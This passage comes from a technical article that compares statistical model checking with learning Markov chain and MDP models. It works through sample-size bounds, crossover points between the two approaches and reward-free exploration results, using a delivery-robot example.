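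For a single formula fixed in advance, learning can still work. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) prove in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* that a learned model's probabilities for LTL properties converge to the true ones as the data grows. But the amount of data needed differs from formula to formula, and no finite amount is enough for all of them. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) gives a sample size for one formula, if the engineer knows a length T such that stopping runs at T changes the probability by at most ε. The number of runs given by Hoeffding's bound, each of length T, is then enough to estimate the probability to within 2ε. With ε = 0.01 that is 18,445 runs again, though T can be very large.

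The obvious solution is to consider only properties whose values are almost settled by the beginning of a run. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove for the related problem of choosing a controller that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, some finite number of moves fixes its value to within ε. Every property with a limit of H moves meets this condition. An owner who wants one learned model to be accurate for every property must therefore limit how many moves a property can cover.

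### Every CTL path formula

Bazille and colleagues obtain a uniform guarantee without a time limit for a smaller language. They consider formulas such as "φ₁ until φ₂", "eventually φ" and "always φ", where φ, φ₁ and φ₂ are CTL formulas about states. Whether a state satisfies a CTL formula depends only on which transitions are possible, so an engineer who knows these can replace φ₁ and φ₂ with the groups of states that satisfy them. Nearly every formula then becomes "stay in group S₁ until reaching group S₂". Formulas about the next move need only the row of the start state.

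The language has infinitely many formulas, but they express at most 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) different "until" properties for the robot, because each of its 20 states is in S₂, in S₁ only, or in neither. LTL has no such limit, since its formulas can depend on the number of tosses.

The engineer can also test a finite list of properties. By the union bound, about 128,000 shared runs are enough to estimate all 3.5 billion properties to within 0.01. Each run must continue until every property is decided, which happens once the robot has entered a group of states it cannot leave and has visited all of them. Bazille and colleagues write that statistical model checking is not designed for uniform accuracy over an infinite set of properties. For this set, counting can achieve that accuracy when the possible transitions are known, though the runs may be very long.

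Knowing which transitions are possible also matters for learning. Suppose the robot is in a crowded lift. On each move it gets out at the front door with probability 0.001, rolls onto the ramp and gets stuck for good with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays in the lift, so it eventually reaches the front door with probability 1/2. If the engineer watches 300 moves and sees neither exit, the robot stays in the lift forever according to her table, and her estimate of the probability that it reaches the front door is 0.

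Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small number to the count of every possible transition, so none has probability 0. Bazille and colleagues choose this number so that smoothing changes a row by at most a tenth of the allowed error. For a state with 2,000 recorded moves, three possible next states and ε = 0.01, an exit the robot never took gets a probability of about 0.0001. The table then has the right transitions, but the ratio of their probabilities may be far off. If the robot took neither exit, smoothing gives each one half of the total probability of leaving, even if the robot is really nine times as likely to leave by the ramp as by the front door.

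How far such errors spread depends on what Bazille and colleagues call conditioning. Take the states from which the robot can still reach its target but has not yet done so. The conditioning, written Cond, is the smallest probability, over these undecided states, of leaving the group within ℓ moves. If no row has a summed error above η, then

error of "eventually reaches the target" < ℓ · η / Cond.

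In each block of ℓ moves, the model adds an error of at most ℓη. At least a fraction Cond of the undecided runs become decided in that block, and later errors no longer affect them. The total error is therefore at most ℓη · (1 + (1 − Cond) + (1 − Cond)² + …), which equals ℓη/Cond.

For the lift, ℓ = 1 and Cond = 0.002. If the engineer estimates the two exits at 0.0005 and 0.0015, the summed error is only 0.001, but the probability of reaching the front door falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The bound allows an error of 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25, because it uses the summed error, while the error in any event's probability is at most half of that. In the guarantee, ℓ/Cond replaces H. It is 500 for the lift, and the number of samples grows with its square.

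The other common assumption is the lower bound on transition probabilities that also helps to detect traps. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) calls this assumption relatively light in many realistic cases, such as chemical systems, because chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates. For a robot, listing the possible moves is usually easier than finding a lower bound on how often each one happens.

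### Two gaps in the proof

To turn the conditioning bound into a number of samples, Bazille and colleagues apply Chen's formula, which limits the error of one probability, to the transitions out of each state. The conditioning bound requires a limit on the sum of the errors in each row. They conclude only that the largest error in a row is at most ε, but then use ε as if it limited the sum. They also divide δ by the number of states but not by the number of transitions out of each state.

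With two or three next states, this does little harm, because the summed error is then exactly twice the largest single error and the conditioning bound allows for an extra factor of 2. For the robot with k = 3, dividing δ correctly raises Hoeffding's number of samples by 16%.

The guarantee fails when a state has many possible next states. Suppose a start state leads to 200 states with equal probability, after which the system cycles through all 200 in a fixed order. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the published rule stops after fewer than 100 runs, so at least 100 of the 200 states have never come directly after the start state in those runs. The true probability of going from the start state to one of these states is at least 0.5, but the smoothed model puts it at 0.01 or less.

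The paper's largest test system has 200 states that all lead to each other with equal probability. The algorithm stopped after about 80,000 moves, or 400 per state. With that many samples, the absolute errors in a row's estimated probabilities typically sum to about 0.54, but the proof requires a sum of at most 0.11. The bound of Weissman and colleagues requires 7,346 moves per state to keep the error at or below 0.1 for every event in every row. The total is 1.5 million moves, about 18 times as many as the algorithm used.

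Another gap is that a refinement of conditioning, which leaves out the states that are certain to reach the target, is sound for "eventually" but not for "until". Suppose the robot always comes back to the lift, whichever exit it takes, so that it is certain to reach every place eventually. The refined conditioning is then perfect, but "the robot reaches the front door without first being on the ramp" still has probability 1/2, and the same small error in the lift's row still moves it to 1/4. Bazille and colleagues used the refined version in their experiments. Without it, the factor that multiplies the error was above 20 on the systems they tested. Because the number of samples grows with the square of that factor, it would be at least 400 times as high.

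*Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Jegourel, Bazille and colleagues, 2019), the extended version, went online the year before the conference paper came out, so it is not a later correction. The conference paper refers readers to it for omitted proofs and details of a test system, but not for the faulty step from single to summed errors. Anyone relying on the theorem should use the bound of Weissman and colleagues for the rows, along with the unrefined conditioning. The idea behind the theorem still works with these changes, but it requires more samples.

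*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) applies a weaker form of this result to models estimated by plain frequencies. It sets the conditioning factor to 1 on the grounds that the factor only corrects for smoothing. But the factor describes how any error in a row, including ordinary sampling error, affects the answer. In the lift example, an error of 0.0005 in each exit is enough to move the answer by 0.25, with or without smoothing.

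### Probability thresholds inside a formula

The CTL guarantee doesn't carry over to PCTL, because PCTL has probability thresholds. Consider again the property of always staying in states with at least a 95% chance of getting back to the depot within 4 moves. Suppose the true chance from "corridor, full" is 95.01% and the model gives 94.99%. An error of only 0.02 percentage points then makes the state unacceptable in the model. If every run passes through this state and all the other states are acceptable, the property has a true probability of 1 but a probability of 0 in the model. More data helps only if the true chance is not exactly 95%, and nobody knows beforehand how close it is.

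The engineer can still bound the outer probability by leaving a margin around the 0.95 threshold. If the model is accurate to within 0.01 for the inner property, states with an estimate above 0.96 are certainly acceptable and states below 0.94 certainly are not. She calculates the outer probability twice, first counting the states in between as acceptable and then as unacceptable. The true probability lies between the two results, apart from the model's error in the outer calculation. If no state falls in between, the threshold adds no error. If an important one does, the range may stretch from 0 to 1, but she at least learns that the answer depends on a state too close to the threshold to classify.

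### When learning costs nothing extra

Bazille and colleagues show that learning a model takes no more data than counting when the property is that the system fails before it returns to its start state, because both methods give exactly the same estimate. Engineers use this property to calculate the mean time between failures.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips from the depot, each ending when it returns or its battery dies. Battery levels don't matter for the example. Every trip begins by going into the corridor. The robot leaves the corridor 1,470 times, 970 times for the depot and 500 times for the ramp. From the ramp it goes back to the corridor 470 times, and 30 times the battery dies there. Counting gives 30/1,000 = 0.03. In the fitted model, the probability q of failure from the corridor satisfies

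q = (500/1,470) · (30/500 + (470/500) · q),

and the solution is again q = 0.03.

Bazille and colleagues prove this by rearranging the recorded trips, but counting visits to each state is enough. On complete trips, the robot leaves every intermediate state as often as it enters it. The recorded average number of visits to each state therefore satisfies the equations that determine the expected number of visits in the fitted model. These equations have only one solution, so the recorded average equals the expected number, and multiplying the visits by the failure rates gives the recorded share of failures.

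The model is as accurate for this property as the engineer's direct count of runs, even if some of its rows are estimated from only a few visits. This accuracy holds only for that property, so she has no guarantee for other answers from the same table until she works one out separately.

### Answering everything means knowing the table

The table is enough to answer every question about 10-move runs, and answers to every question would be enough to reconstruct the table, because "the next state is 'lift, half'" is a property too. If a method could answer every property from every start state to within ε, the engineer could ask it about each of the 400 transitions and fill in the table with entries accurate to within ε. The method therefore needs at least as many samples as learning the rows to that accuracy, which in the worst case takes a number proportional to S·k/ε². A cleverer method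 could save only the additional samples needed because errors build up over H moves.

If the method answers only questions about runs from the depot, she can still recover the rows of common states. Suppose the robot is at "corridor, half" after 3 moves in 50% of runs, and in 32.5% of all runs it is there and goes to "lift, half" next. Dividing 32.5% by 50% gives a transition probability of 0.65. If both answers are accurate to within 0.01, the result is accurate to within 0.034. For a state that the robot is in only 1% of the time, the same errors can make the result useless, but the rows of such rare states hardly affect any property of runs from the depot.

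A short list of properties reveals far less, because many different tables give the same probabilities for the robot's six properties.

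## Where the costs cross when the controller is fixed

With a fixed controller, the delivery robot's table has 20 rows. To compare the sampling needed to learn them with the sampling needed to test N properties, the engineer has to count both in moves.

### Fresh runs for each property

Testing N properties on fresh runs takes N · H · ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) moves. Learning the table well enough for every property of an H-move run takes S · H² · ln(S(2^k − 2)/δ)/(2ε²) moves, where k is the number of possible next states. Setting the two equal and canceling H/(2ε²) on both sides leaves

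N · ln(2N/δ) = S · H · ln(S(2^k − 2)/δ).

For k = 3, the right-hand side is 200 · ln(2,400) = 1,556.6. N appears both inside and outside the logarithm, so the engineer has to find the crossover by trying values. The left-hand side is 175 · ln(7,000) = 1,549.4 at N = 175 and 1,559.3 at N = 176, so the crossover is 176 properties. If every state can follow every other, the right-hand side is 200 · 19.854 = 3,970.9. The left-hand side is 3,968.4 at N = 409 and 3,979.1 at N = 410, so the crossover is 410 properties.

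The crossover doesn't depend on the error ε, because the number of moves grows as 1/ε² for both routes. But ε still determines whether the engineer can practically reach it. At the crossover of 176 properties, either route takes 78 million moves if ε = 0.01, which is about 30 years with one robot. If ε = 0.05, one robot would need about 14 months.

### Shared runs

If all properties share the same runs, the factor N in front of the logarithm disappears:

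ln(2N/δ) = S · H · ln(S(2^k − 2)/δ), so N = (δ/2) · exp( S · H · ln(S(2^k − 2)/δ) ).

For k = 3 this is 0.025 · exp(1,556.6) ≈ 0.025 · 10⁶⁷⁶, or about 10⁶⁷⁴ properties. For k = 20 it is about 10¹⁷²³. Nobody will ever write a list that long, so for any list someone could write, testing on shared runs takes fewer samples than learning the model with a uniform guarantee.

In principle, though, there are enough properties that learning the model takes fewer moves than testing, if someone wants a guarantee for all of them. With 3 possible next states at each step, at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different runs start at the depot. Every set of these runs defines a property, which makes about 10¹⁷⁷⁷⁵ properties. By the union bound, testing them all on shared runs would take about 2 billion moves, 26 times as many as learning the model.

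### What moves the crossover

The first row of the table describes the robot with 20 states, 10 moves per run, 3 possible next states and ε = 0.01. Each other row changes one of these numbers.

| Case | Moves to learn the model | Crossover, fresh runs | Crossover, shared runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot as above | 78 million | 176 | 10⁶⁷⁴ |
| 20 possible next states | 199 million | 410 | 10¹⁷²³ |
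| 40 states | 170 million | 355 | 10¹⁴⁷¹ |
| 200 states | 1.0 billion | 1,804 | 10⁸⁷⁵⁹ |
| 100 moves per run | 7.8 billion | 1,422 | 10⁶⁷⁵⁹ |
| ε = 0.001 | 7.8 billion | 176 | 10⁶⁷⁴ |

With fresh runs, the crossover grows roughly in proportion to S · H. Longer runs favor testing because the number of moves needed grows with H for a test and with H² for the model. The calculated crossover also rises, from 176 to 1,422, if an engineer compares 78 million moves with a number of runs and forgets that each run has 10 moves.

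Prior knowledge can move the crossover much further in the other direction. If the engineer knows that a robot with an empty battery stays where it is, the crossover falls from 176 to 132. If she knows everything except one slip probability, the crossover falls to 7 when slips can matter on all 10 moves, and to 1 when the robot makes at most 3 moves on the ramp.

### Tests that allow no failures

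An engineer who only wants to show that each failure probability is at most ε needs ln(N/δ)/ε runs per property, provided that no failure occurs. With fresh runs, the equation becomes

N · ln(N/δ) = S · H · ln(S(2^k − 2)/δ) / (2ε).

For k = 3, the right-hand side is 77,832 and the crossover is about 6,600 properties. The error no longer cancels, so the crossover rises to almost 56,000 properties at ε = 0.001.

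This comparison favors the tests, because they only show that a probability is below 1%, while the model has to give every probability to within 1%. The model needs far fewer samples if it only has to support the weaker claim. Suppose the engineer accepts a property when the model puts its failure probability at 0.001 or less, and wants to be sure that the true probability is below 0.01. The relative entropy between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance is 0.0141. If any property had a true probability of at least 0.01 and a model probability of at most 0.001, the relative entropy between real runs and the model's runs would be at least 0.0141. The average of that relative entropy is at most H(k − 1)/n, where n is the number of moves recorded from each state. By Markov's inequality, 10 · 2/(0.05 · 0.0141), or about 28,400 moves per state, are therefore enough to keep the chance of wrongly accepting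 any property below 5%.

The whole table then takes about 570,000 moves, and the crossover with fresh runs falls from 6,600 to 78. The higher figure mostly reflects the difference between the two claims, so it is weak evidence for testing. Shared runs still take fewer moves for any realistic list of properties.

### How rough these numbers are

Both formulas are upper bounds, so a better proof can change the crossover even if the robot stays the same. If the engineer replaces the H² formula for the model with the one based on relative entropy, the model takes 40 million moves and the crossover falls from 176 to 97. If she keeps the H² formula but uses the Clopper-Pearson interval for the tests, the crossover rises to about 230.

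Statisticians have also tightened the bounds on the model's rows. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves on a standard bound for the relative entropy between observed and true frequencies, with larger gains when there are many possible outcomes. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with sharper intervals for single transitions and also uses what is already known about the system's structure. For example, a state with two possible next states has only one unknown probability. On the paper's benchmark systems, learning every transition to a given accuracy took 1.22 to 3.09 times fewer samples, with an average of 1.75. To check only one property, the method could skip transitions that did not affect it, and it reached the same precision with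 2 to 134 times fewer samples.

A large-sample approximation suggests that the model needs even fewer moves. The robot's table has 20 · 2 = 40 free probabilities when k = 3. If the engineer fits them to a large number m of ordinary runs, 2m times the relative entropy between real runs and the model's runs approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom. This quantity is then below 55.8 in about 95% of cases. When it is, Pinsker's inequality limits the largest error of any property to √(55.8/(4m)), which is 0.01 for m = 139,400. Those runs contain about 1.4 million moves, instead of 78 million.

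With the same kind of approximation for the tests, the crossover is 8 properties for fresh runs and about 600 billion for shared runs. This calculation gives no guarantee for a finite number of runs, and it is least reliable when the robot rarely visits some states. But it shows that most of the 78 million moves are needed only for the certainty of the proof. Without that certainty, learning may already take fewer moves than fresh runs for a list of ten properties. Either way, shared runs take fewer moves than learning for any list a person could write.

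### When an engineer needs fresh runs

The choice between fresh and shared runs therefore matters much more than the exact crossover, and it often depends on whether anyone saved the runs. The 41,471 runs that test 100 properties take up less than half a megabyte if each state fits in one byte, though storage can be expensive for a system that records video. Many engineers still don't have the runs, because the software checks each one and then discards it. Budde and colleagues describe statistical model checking as needing only a constant amount of memory, whereas learning a model takes memory that grows with the square of the number of states.

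Old recordings also stop being useful when the system changes. If someone replaces the robot's wheels, the engineer needs new runs, but she can test all 100 properties on one shared set of 414,710 moves. Relearning a model's four ramp rows takes about 16 million moves by the H² formula and roughly 400,000 at most by the large-sample approximation, so frequent changes don't clearly favor learning a model.

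When properties need different test conditions, such as different starting states, the number of moves needed for testing depends on the number of separate sets of runs. With 1,000 properties, each set takes 52,983 runs, or 529,830 moves, so by the H² formula the model needs fewer moves than testing from 147 sets upward. Twenty starting states, each with its own set of runs, would be far below that threshold, so testing would need fewer moves.

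The model covers several test conditions only if its rows are the same in all of them. Changing the starting state leaves the rows the same, but putting ice on the ramp changes them. So the engineer should check why the properties need separate sets of runs before she counts those sets as a reason to learn a model.

### Fitting a model to the shared runs

After testing 100 properties on 41,471 shared runs, she can also build a usable model without moving the robot again, by counting the transitions in the same recordings to fill in the table. The direct counts guarantee the 100 listed probabilities to within 0.01. For every other property of a 10-move run from the depot, the H² formula guarantees the table's answers only to within about 0.14, while the large-sample approximation gives 0.018. She needs the 78 million moves only if she wants a guarantee of 0.01 for every property at once.

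The table's answers can even be more accurate than the counts. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) compares direct averaging with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates each state's value from the estimated values of the states that follow it. When applied to a stored set of runs with a separate estimate for every state, temporal-difference learning gives the same answer as fitting the table and calculating from it.

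Their example is a shop that shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click all reach the same checkout page, where some buy. Suppose each version gets 1,000 visitors, 10% of them click, and 5% of those who reach the checkout buy. Direct counting finds about 5 sales per version, so the typical error is about 45% of the true rate. The model multiplies each version's click rate, which comes from its own 1,000 visitors, by a purchase rate that comes from all 10,000 checkout visits. Its typical error is about 10%. Direct counting would need about 18 times as many visitors to match that.

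Cheikhi and Russo prove that, as the number of runs grows, the model's mean squared error divided by that of direct counting approaches a number they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a starting state s and a later state s′, take the share of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. The coefficient is a weighted average of this share over all states s′, with more weight on states that runs from s visit often and from which the next move has a large effect on the outcome. In the web shop, only 1% of checkout visits come from any one version, and the coefficient is 0.055. If no two versions led to a common page, it would be 1, and the model would have no advantage.

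They also simulated a system with layers of 5 states each and runs of up to 120 steps. With 2,000 runs, the model's squared error was about 5 times smaller than that of direct averaging. For the difference in value between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller. Once runs from the two states reach a common state, the model uses the same estimate for the rest of both runs, so any error in that estimate cancels in the difference.

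The robot seems to gain nothing from this, because all its runs start at the depot. Every visit to another state comes after a visit to the depot, so the coefficient is 1. This is also why the fitted model gave exactly the same failure probability as the count in the 1,000-trip example.

But the table can still help when one run, or one property, uses the same row several times. Suppose every run enters the lift once, early on, and the robot stays there with probability 0.1 on each move. The probability that it stays for three moves in a row is then 0.001. In 41,471 runs, the engineer expects to see this about 41 times, so an estimate from those counts has a typical error of 16%. With the model, the engineer estimates the 0.1 from more than 46,000 moves and cubes the result, which has a typical error of about 4%.

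The gain is largest for rare events that consist of several fairly common moves. Suppose a failure takes three slips in a row, each with probability 0.01, so that it happens once in a million attempts. If the engineer can start the robot before each slip and record 10,000 moves from each position, she will see about 100 slips at each and can estimate the failure probability with a typical error of 17%. Direct counting would need about 34 million attempts for the same accuracy. The model doesn't help in this way if the failure is a single move with a probability of one in a million, because she still has to wait for that move to happen.

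Cheng and Weare (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*. In the systems they study, the time until the rare event grows exponentially with the number of states, although each move along the way remains fairly likely. To reach a fixed relative accuracy, direct counting then needs exponentially many moves, while the model needs only polynomially many. They call the usual worst-case analysis of such estimates "wildly pessimistic" for this setting. Their proof requires runs that start from all over the system, so it doesn't apply to data from a robot that always starts at the depot.

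Both results describe what happens as the number of runs grows, so neither gives the engineer a guarantee for the number of runs she has. They also assume she stores all her data before fitting the model. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (2026) notes that it is unclear what Cheikhi and Russo's result implies for algorithms that learn while the data come in.

The gain also depends on the Markov property. Suppose the lift sometimes gets stuck, so that the robot stays there for a first move with probability 0.1 but for each further move with probability 0.5. The true probability of staying for three moves is 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.025. The table has only one row for the lift, with an average staying probability of 0.167, so the model estimates 0.167³, or about 0.005. More runs don't correct this error, but the direct count gives the right answer. The engineer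 can add "has already waited" to the state, but then she has two lift rows to learn, each from fewer moves. Cheikhi and Russo describe the same conflict in the web shop. If buyers behave differently depending on which version they saw, the checkout state has to include the version, and then there is nothing left to pool. They leave open how to choose the right amount of detail from data.

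## Where the costs cross when the controller is still to be chosen

An owner who has not chosen a controller may ask for the highest or lowest probability, under any controller, that the battery runs out within 10 moves. The lowest is 1 minus the highest probability that the battery lasts, so both questions require a maximum over all controllers. To find it, the engineer has to learn what every action does in every state that matters. Even one such property therefore takes far more samples than a test with a fixed controller. Further properties add relatively few, so the number of properties at which a learned model needs fewer samples than separate tests is much smaller than with a fixed controller.

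### What runs under one controller leave out

As with testing a new controller, the engineer can't learn about an action from recordings in which the robot never takes it. If the usual controller never moves the robot forward from the ramp when the battery is low, the engineer can't tell whether that move is harmless or always runs the battery flat. The highest probability of a dead battery may depend on which is true.

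If she lets the robot choose its actions at random, a run matches any given controller on all ten actions with probability 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. She would need about 19 billion runs to get 18,445 that match that controller.

Cutting the runs into single moves and filling in the table, which now has 20 · 4 = 80 rows, takes much less sampling. If the estimated probability of every event in every row is within ε/H of the true value, the earlier bound of ε on the model's error holds under every controller, and so for the maximum too. With sampling on request and 3 possible next states, the H² formula gives 367 million moves for 80 rows, compared with 78 million for 20 rows.

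If the engineer can't sample on request, the states that the robot rarely reaches become a problem. They hardly affected the answer when the controller was fixed, but a different controller may reach them often. For example, the robot may be on the ramp with a low battery in one recorded run out of 1,000, while another controller takes it there every time. Random actions don't help much, because a state that can only be reached by ten particular actions in a row turns up in about one random run in a million. The engineer therefore has to explore by running controllers designed to reach the states she knows little about.

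### From a property to a reward

Most of the theory of exploration comes from reinforcement learning, where a controller earns a reward on each move and the goal is to maximize the average total. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses a standard construction to turn a temporal property into such a reward. The construction adds to the state a small automaton, called a monitor, that tracks the run's progress toward satisfying the property.

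For "the robot stands in the lift for three moves in a row", the monitor counts consecutive moves in the lift and stops permanently at 3. Each new state pairs a robot state with a count from 0 to 3, which gives 20 × 4 = 80 states. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the count first reaches 3, and 0 on every other move. Its total reward is 1 if the run satisfies the property and 0 if not, so the average total is the property's probability. The best controller can depend on the count, so it may act differently after two moves in the lift than after one.

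The 80 pairs and 4 actions make 320 rows, but only 80 of them have to come from data, because the engineer knows how the monitor moves and the robot moves the same way whatever the count is. Fu and Topcu's algorithm treats a robot state with enough visits as known for every monitor state. The number of times the algorithm updates its controller therefore depends on the size of the system and not on the property, although their overall bound on time and samples also grows with the monitor.

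For a property without a time limit, such as "the robot always eventually returns to the depot", the robot is rewarded for entering a group of states where some choice of actions keeps it inside and brings it back to the depot again and again. To find these groups, the engineer must know which transitions are possible. Fu and Topcu assume that the algorithm has found all the transitions once it has visited every state often enough, which may be false if a transition happens only once in a million moves.

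Their algorithm explores for one property at a time. In each round it follows a controller that is likely either to satisfy that property or to reach a poorly known state. The data it collects may be sparse in the states that matter for a different property.

### Exploring once and computing later

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage algorithm that collects the data before any reward is revealed.

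In the exploration stage, it first estimates how often each controller would bring the robot to each state at each move. It does this move by move, using what it has learned about the earlier moves. It then looks for a good mixture of controllers, from which it draws one at random before each run. Let d(s, a, h) be the probability that, under the mixture, the robot is in state s at move h and takes action a. Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the algorithm maximizes

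Σ log d(s, a, h)

over all states, actions and moves. The logarithm makes it expensive to neglect any combination that the robot can reach. At the maximum, shifting a little weight to some other controller π cannot increase the sum. The rate of change in that direction is Σ d_π/d − S·A·H, where d_π stands for the same probabilities under π, so

Σ d_π(s, a, h) / d(s, a, h) ≤ S · A · H.

For the robot, the right-hand side is 20 · 4 · 10 = 800. If some controller is certain to be in the lift at move 7 and go forward, the mixture does the same with probability at least 1/800. If even the best controller does this only 1% of the time, the mixture's probability may be lower than 1/800, but errors in that row then matter less.

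In the second stage, the algorithm receives the reward functions and computes a controller for each from the stored runs. It fills in a table and works backward as before, but subtracts a penalty from the value of each action, with larger penalties for actions that have few recorded moves. This keeps the controller away from actions whose good results might be luck. With high probability, the computed value is at most what the controller really achieves, and the proof also shows that this value is within ε of the true maximum. The engineer therefore gets an estimate of the property's probability along with the controller. If the property is a failure, she has to add ε to the computed value to be safe, because that value may be too low.

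Li and colleagues prove two guarantees for this algorithm, both up to constants and logarithms and only for sufficiently small ε:

- About S·A·H³/ε² runs are enough for a list of reward functions, if the length of the list is at most polynomial in S, A and H and nobody used the data to choose them.
- About S²·A·H³/ε² runs are enough for all reward functions at once, even if an adversary chooses them.

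In the worst case, a single reward function known from the start also takes about S·A·H³/ε² runs. By this measure, a whole list of properties needs about as many runs as one property. The proof applies the union bound to the list, as in testing on shared runs, so the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

The second guarantee has an extra factor of S because the engineer has to learn more about each row. For one property, she uses a row only to average a fixed set of numbers, the chances of success from each possible next state. If the guarantee has to cover every property, those numbers could be anything, so she needs the probability of every event in the row. That takes a number of moves proportional to the number of possible next states, as it does for a single row of the fixed-controller table.

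### Lower bounds, and the powers of H

No algorithm can avoid the factor S² if it has to be ready for every reward function. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this takes at least about S²·A·H²/ε² runs in the worst case. Their hard example is built from states where each of A actions leads to roughly S end states with almost equal probabilities. A reward function can favor any of the end states, so the engineer has to know the small differences in probability for all of them to pick the best action. For one such state, that takes S·A/ε² runs. The example has about S of these states as the leaves of a binary tree, and each run visits only one leaf, which multiplies the number of runs by S. The robot then stays in its end state and collects a reward on every remaining move. This makes the effect of a small difference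 in probability on the total reward H times as large, which multiplies the number of runs by H².

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, raise this lower bound to S²·A·H³/ε² for systems whose table can change from one move to the next. They let the robot wait at the top of the tree, so it can enter at any of about H moves and find different probabilities each time. The new lower bound matches the best upper bound and confirms a conjecture by Li and colleagues.

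The delivery robot is an easier case because its table stays the same throughout a run and a property earns a total reward of at most 1, while these theorems allow a reward of up to 1 on each of the H moves. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits the total reward to 1 and cites a lower bound of S²·A/ε². According to Li and colleagues, the paper's algorithm needs about H²·S²·A/ε² runs if each move can earn up to 1 and the table doesn't change. Limiting the total to 1 removes the H² factor, leaving about S²·A/ε² runs. For the robot at ε = 0.01, this reduces the number of runs from 16 billion to 16 million.

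### How small ε has to be

The condition that ε must be sufficiently small can matter more than the main formula. Before Li and colleagues' algorithm can choose its mixture, it has to estimate how often each controller reaches each state, which takes H⁶·A⁴·S⁴/ε runs according to Ridel and Cohen. For the robot at ε = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ runs, five million times the main term. The main term is larger only when ε is below 1/(S·A·H)³, which is about 2 in a billion for this robot.

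Ridel and Cohen reduce the preparation to H⁴·A·S²/ε runs. They use a single learning algorithm throughout the search instead of estimating the table anew for each step. For each combination of state, action and move, the algorithm receives an artificial reward of 1/(c + number of visits), where c is a constant, so it favours the combinations it has visited least. The main term is now larger than the preparation when ε is below 1/(S·H), which is 0.005 for the robot. At ε = 0.01 the preparation still takes twice as many runs as the main term, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap to the lower bound remains when the required accuracy is low.

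The next table gives the number of runs for the robot at ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | Formula | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| A list of properties, Li and colleagues | S·A·H³/ε² + H⁶·A⁴·S⁴/ε | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| A list of properties, Ridel and Cohen | S·A·H³/ε² + H⁴·A·S²/ε | 2.4 billion |
| Every reward function, earlier bound by Ménard and colleagues | S²·A·H³/ε² | 16 billion |
| Every property, if the table never changes | S²·A/ε² | 16 million |

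At this accuracy, Li and colleagues' bound for covering a list is far higher than the bound for covering every reward function at once. The last row has the lowest figure because only it uses both of the robot's advantages, so it isn't evidence that covering every property takes fewer samples than covering a list.

### The two crossovers

Suppose the engineer explores afresh for each of N properties. By the main terms, this takes N·S·A·H³/ε² runs, and a guarantee for every property takes S²·A·H³/ε². The two are equal when

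N = S,

which is 20 properties for the robot. If she explores once and uses the same data for the whole list, the cost grows with ln N instead of N, and the crossover is at

ln N = S, so N = e²⁰, or about 500 million properties.

The number of actions, the length of the runs and ε all cancel. With a fixed controller, the crossovers were in the hundreds for fresh runs and above 10⁶⁷⁰ for shared runs. The crossovers are much lower here because the engineer now has to explore all the states and actions even for one property.

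The figure of 500 million is very rough, because any constant that the formulas leave out ends up in the exponent. If the guarantee for every property really takes half as many samples, relative to the list, as the formulas give, the crossover falls to e¹⁰, about 22,000. If it takes twice as many, the crossover rises to e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) gives some independent support for a crossover that grows exponentially with S. It points out that the lower bound of Jin and colleagues uses at least exp(S) reward functions, so the bound doesn't rule out a guarantee that needs fewer samples for shorter lists.

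With sampling on request, the engineer can keep the constants. Take properties like the battery property, which need no monitor. For each of them, every row has to predict ten averages, one for each number of moves left. If all of these are accurate to within ε/H, the errors over the run add up to at most ε. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for N properties on shared data,

n = H² · ln(2·S·A·H·N/δ) / (2ε²)

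moves for each of the 80 rows. For every property at once, the earlier formula with S·A rows applies. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the totals are:

| Guarantee | Moves |
|---|---|
| One property | 415 million |
| 100 properties on shared data | 599 million |
| Every property, any state can follow | 850 million |
| Every property, 3 possible next states | 367 million |

If any state can follow any other, the crossover is 2 properties with fresh data and about 52,000 with shared data. If each state has only 3 possible next states, the formula covering all properties gives fewer moves than the formula for a single property, so the engineer gets the complete guarantee without extra sampling.

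These crossovers are lower than 20 and 500 million because the formula adds S to the logarithm rather than multiplying the two, and with 20 states the rest of the logarithm is not negligible. Even with 1,000 states, the crossover with fresh data is 40 properties instead of 1,000.

A method built for one property can need far fewer samples than its bound, though, because it can ignore the rows that don't affect the answer, as the method of Meggendorfer and colleagues does. An owner with two or three properties that involve only a small part of the building may therefore do better by exploring separately for each. For a longer list, the engineer should explore once and store the moves. She has to estimate a table from them in any case, so she only has to decide how accurate to make it.

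### Any weighting of a few objectives

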